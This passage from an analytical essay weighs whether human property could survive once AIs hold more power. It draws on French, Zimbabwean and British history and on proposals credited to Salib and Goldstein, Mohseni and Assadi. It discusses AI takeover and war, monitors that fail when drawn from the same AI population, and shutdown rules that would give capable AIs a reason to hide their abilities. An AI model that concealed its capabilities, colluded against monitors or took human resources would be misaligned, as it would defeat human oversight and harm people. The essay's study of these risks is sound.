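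A constitution is easier for humans to arrange, because they still write the laws. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight, and would fine violations according to how much they helped the AI gain power. But once humans are too weak to enforce these rules, something else must. Mohseni points out that this must be either another AI, in which case the outcome depends on how much that AI cares about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

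Developers try to shape an AI's goals when they train it, which gives humans one advantage over earlier elites. Pinochet could write rules for the politicians who came after him, but he could not shape what they wanted. If developers succeed, human property will have a safeguard that no aristocracy had. If they fail, written rules are unlikely to make up for it.

Outside enforcers would probably also have to be AIs. In Mohseni's model of competing AIs, those that respect human property grow more slowly than selfish ones that keep everything for themselves. Suppose respectful AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch 40 per cent of selfish AIs and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 20 per cent, and the selfish AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as selfish AIs become more common. Once more than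 half of the population is selfish, the expected penalty falls below 10 per cent and selfish AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The human equivalent of a loyal army is the ability to shut AIs down or damage what they need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose a conflict. Even if the system sometimes failed, a fair chance of heavy losses could deter an attack. But the threat weakens if AI output grows faster than the damage humans can do, which Mohseni's formula represents as a fall in γ. A rule that shuts down any AI above a certain level of ability would also give every capable AI a reason to hide its ability, including one that means no harm.

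Shared ownership looks more promising. The buyers of confiscated land in France were safe partly because they were numerous and a challenge to one title threatened the others. If AIs bought land and shares from humans, their own titles would depend on the validity of human ownership, and they might hold stakes in the same companies as humans. This fits Assadi's proposal well. But AIs could use ownership records to cancel only the holdings that humans still had. The French law of 1814 similarly returned unsold land to the émigrés but left sold land with its buyers.

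Finally, AIs might need humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still need them even if AIs were better at every task. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because this would free its computing for more valuable work. But people use energy, so an AI that was short of energy might prefer to do without them. Mohseni adds that AIs could need human work in general while paying each person very little. If many groups offer the same service, they bid the price down until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

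Being needed also protects workers better than owners. Zimbabwe's white farmers were useful in the 1980s because they knew how to run large farms. A shareholder who contributes only a legal claim is easier to replace.

### How fast power would pass

British landowners had 79 years between the first Reform Act and the loss of the Lords' veto, and the last hereditary peers did not leave Parliament until 2026. Families had time to sell land, buy shares and set up trusts, and at each stage they still had some influence over what came next.

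A slow transfer also reduces the danger of war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's illustrations, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. If all resources are worth 100, fighting is worth an expected 40 to humans. By Powell's reasoning, humans should fight at once if they expect the AIs' chance of winning to jump above 75 per cent, because a later settlement might leave them with less than 40. If the chance rises by one percentage point a year, no single change is large enough to give humans a reason to fight.

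But going slowly leads to the same outcome. Once the AIs were certain to win, humans could count on no more than 20, the amount a war would destroy. If the AIs could win without destroying anything, humans could count on nothing. Going slowly helps humans only if they use the time to build safeguards that do not depend on winning a war.

The proposals for what humans should do before AIs become more powerful conflict with each other. Mohseni wants humans to secure commitments from AIs while humans can still halt development, since later terms will reflect the AIs' greater strength. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant AIs property rights early, which would help AIs become stronger. Salib and Goldstein respond that duties could limit this growth, and that without rights a dangerous AI would have every reason to attack anyway.

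Assadi's case, more than any other, depends on gradual change, because AIs must become property owners under human law before they can do without humans. He expects this to happen because AIs are far better at some tasks than at others, so humans and AIs should need each other for a while. The main threat to his forecast is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. This depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

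Estimates of r are very uncertain. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research, but chips and data also increased during those years. In an explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

Evidence from inside AI companies could change this estimate. METR, which informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, studied one developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But a company's research can speed up simply because it has bought more chips. An intelligence explosion would be likely only if research kept accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

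Even without an explosion, the change could be much faster than anything in British history. The ten-year guarantee at Lancaster House was long enough for a white farmer to collect most of what his land was worth to him. AIs would start with no property, and ten years might not be long enough for them to acquire so much under human law that they would hesitate to undermine that law.
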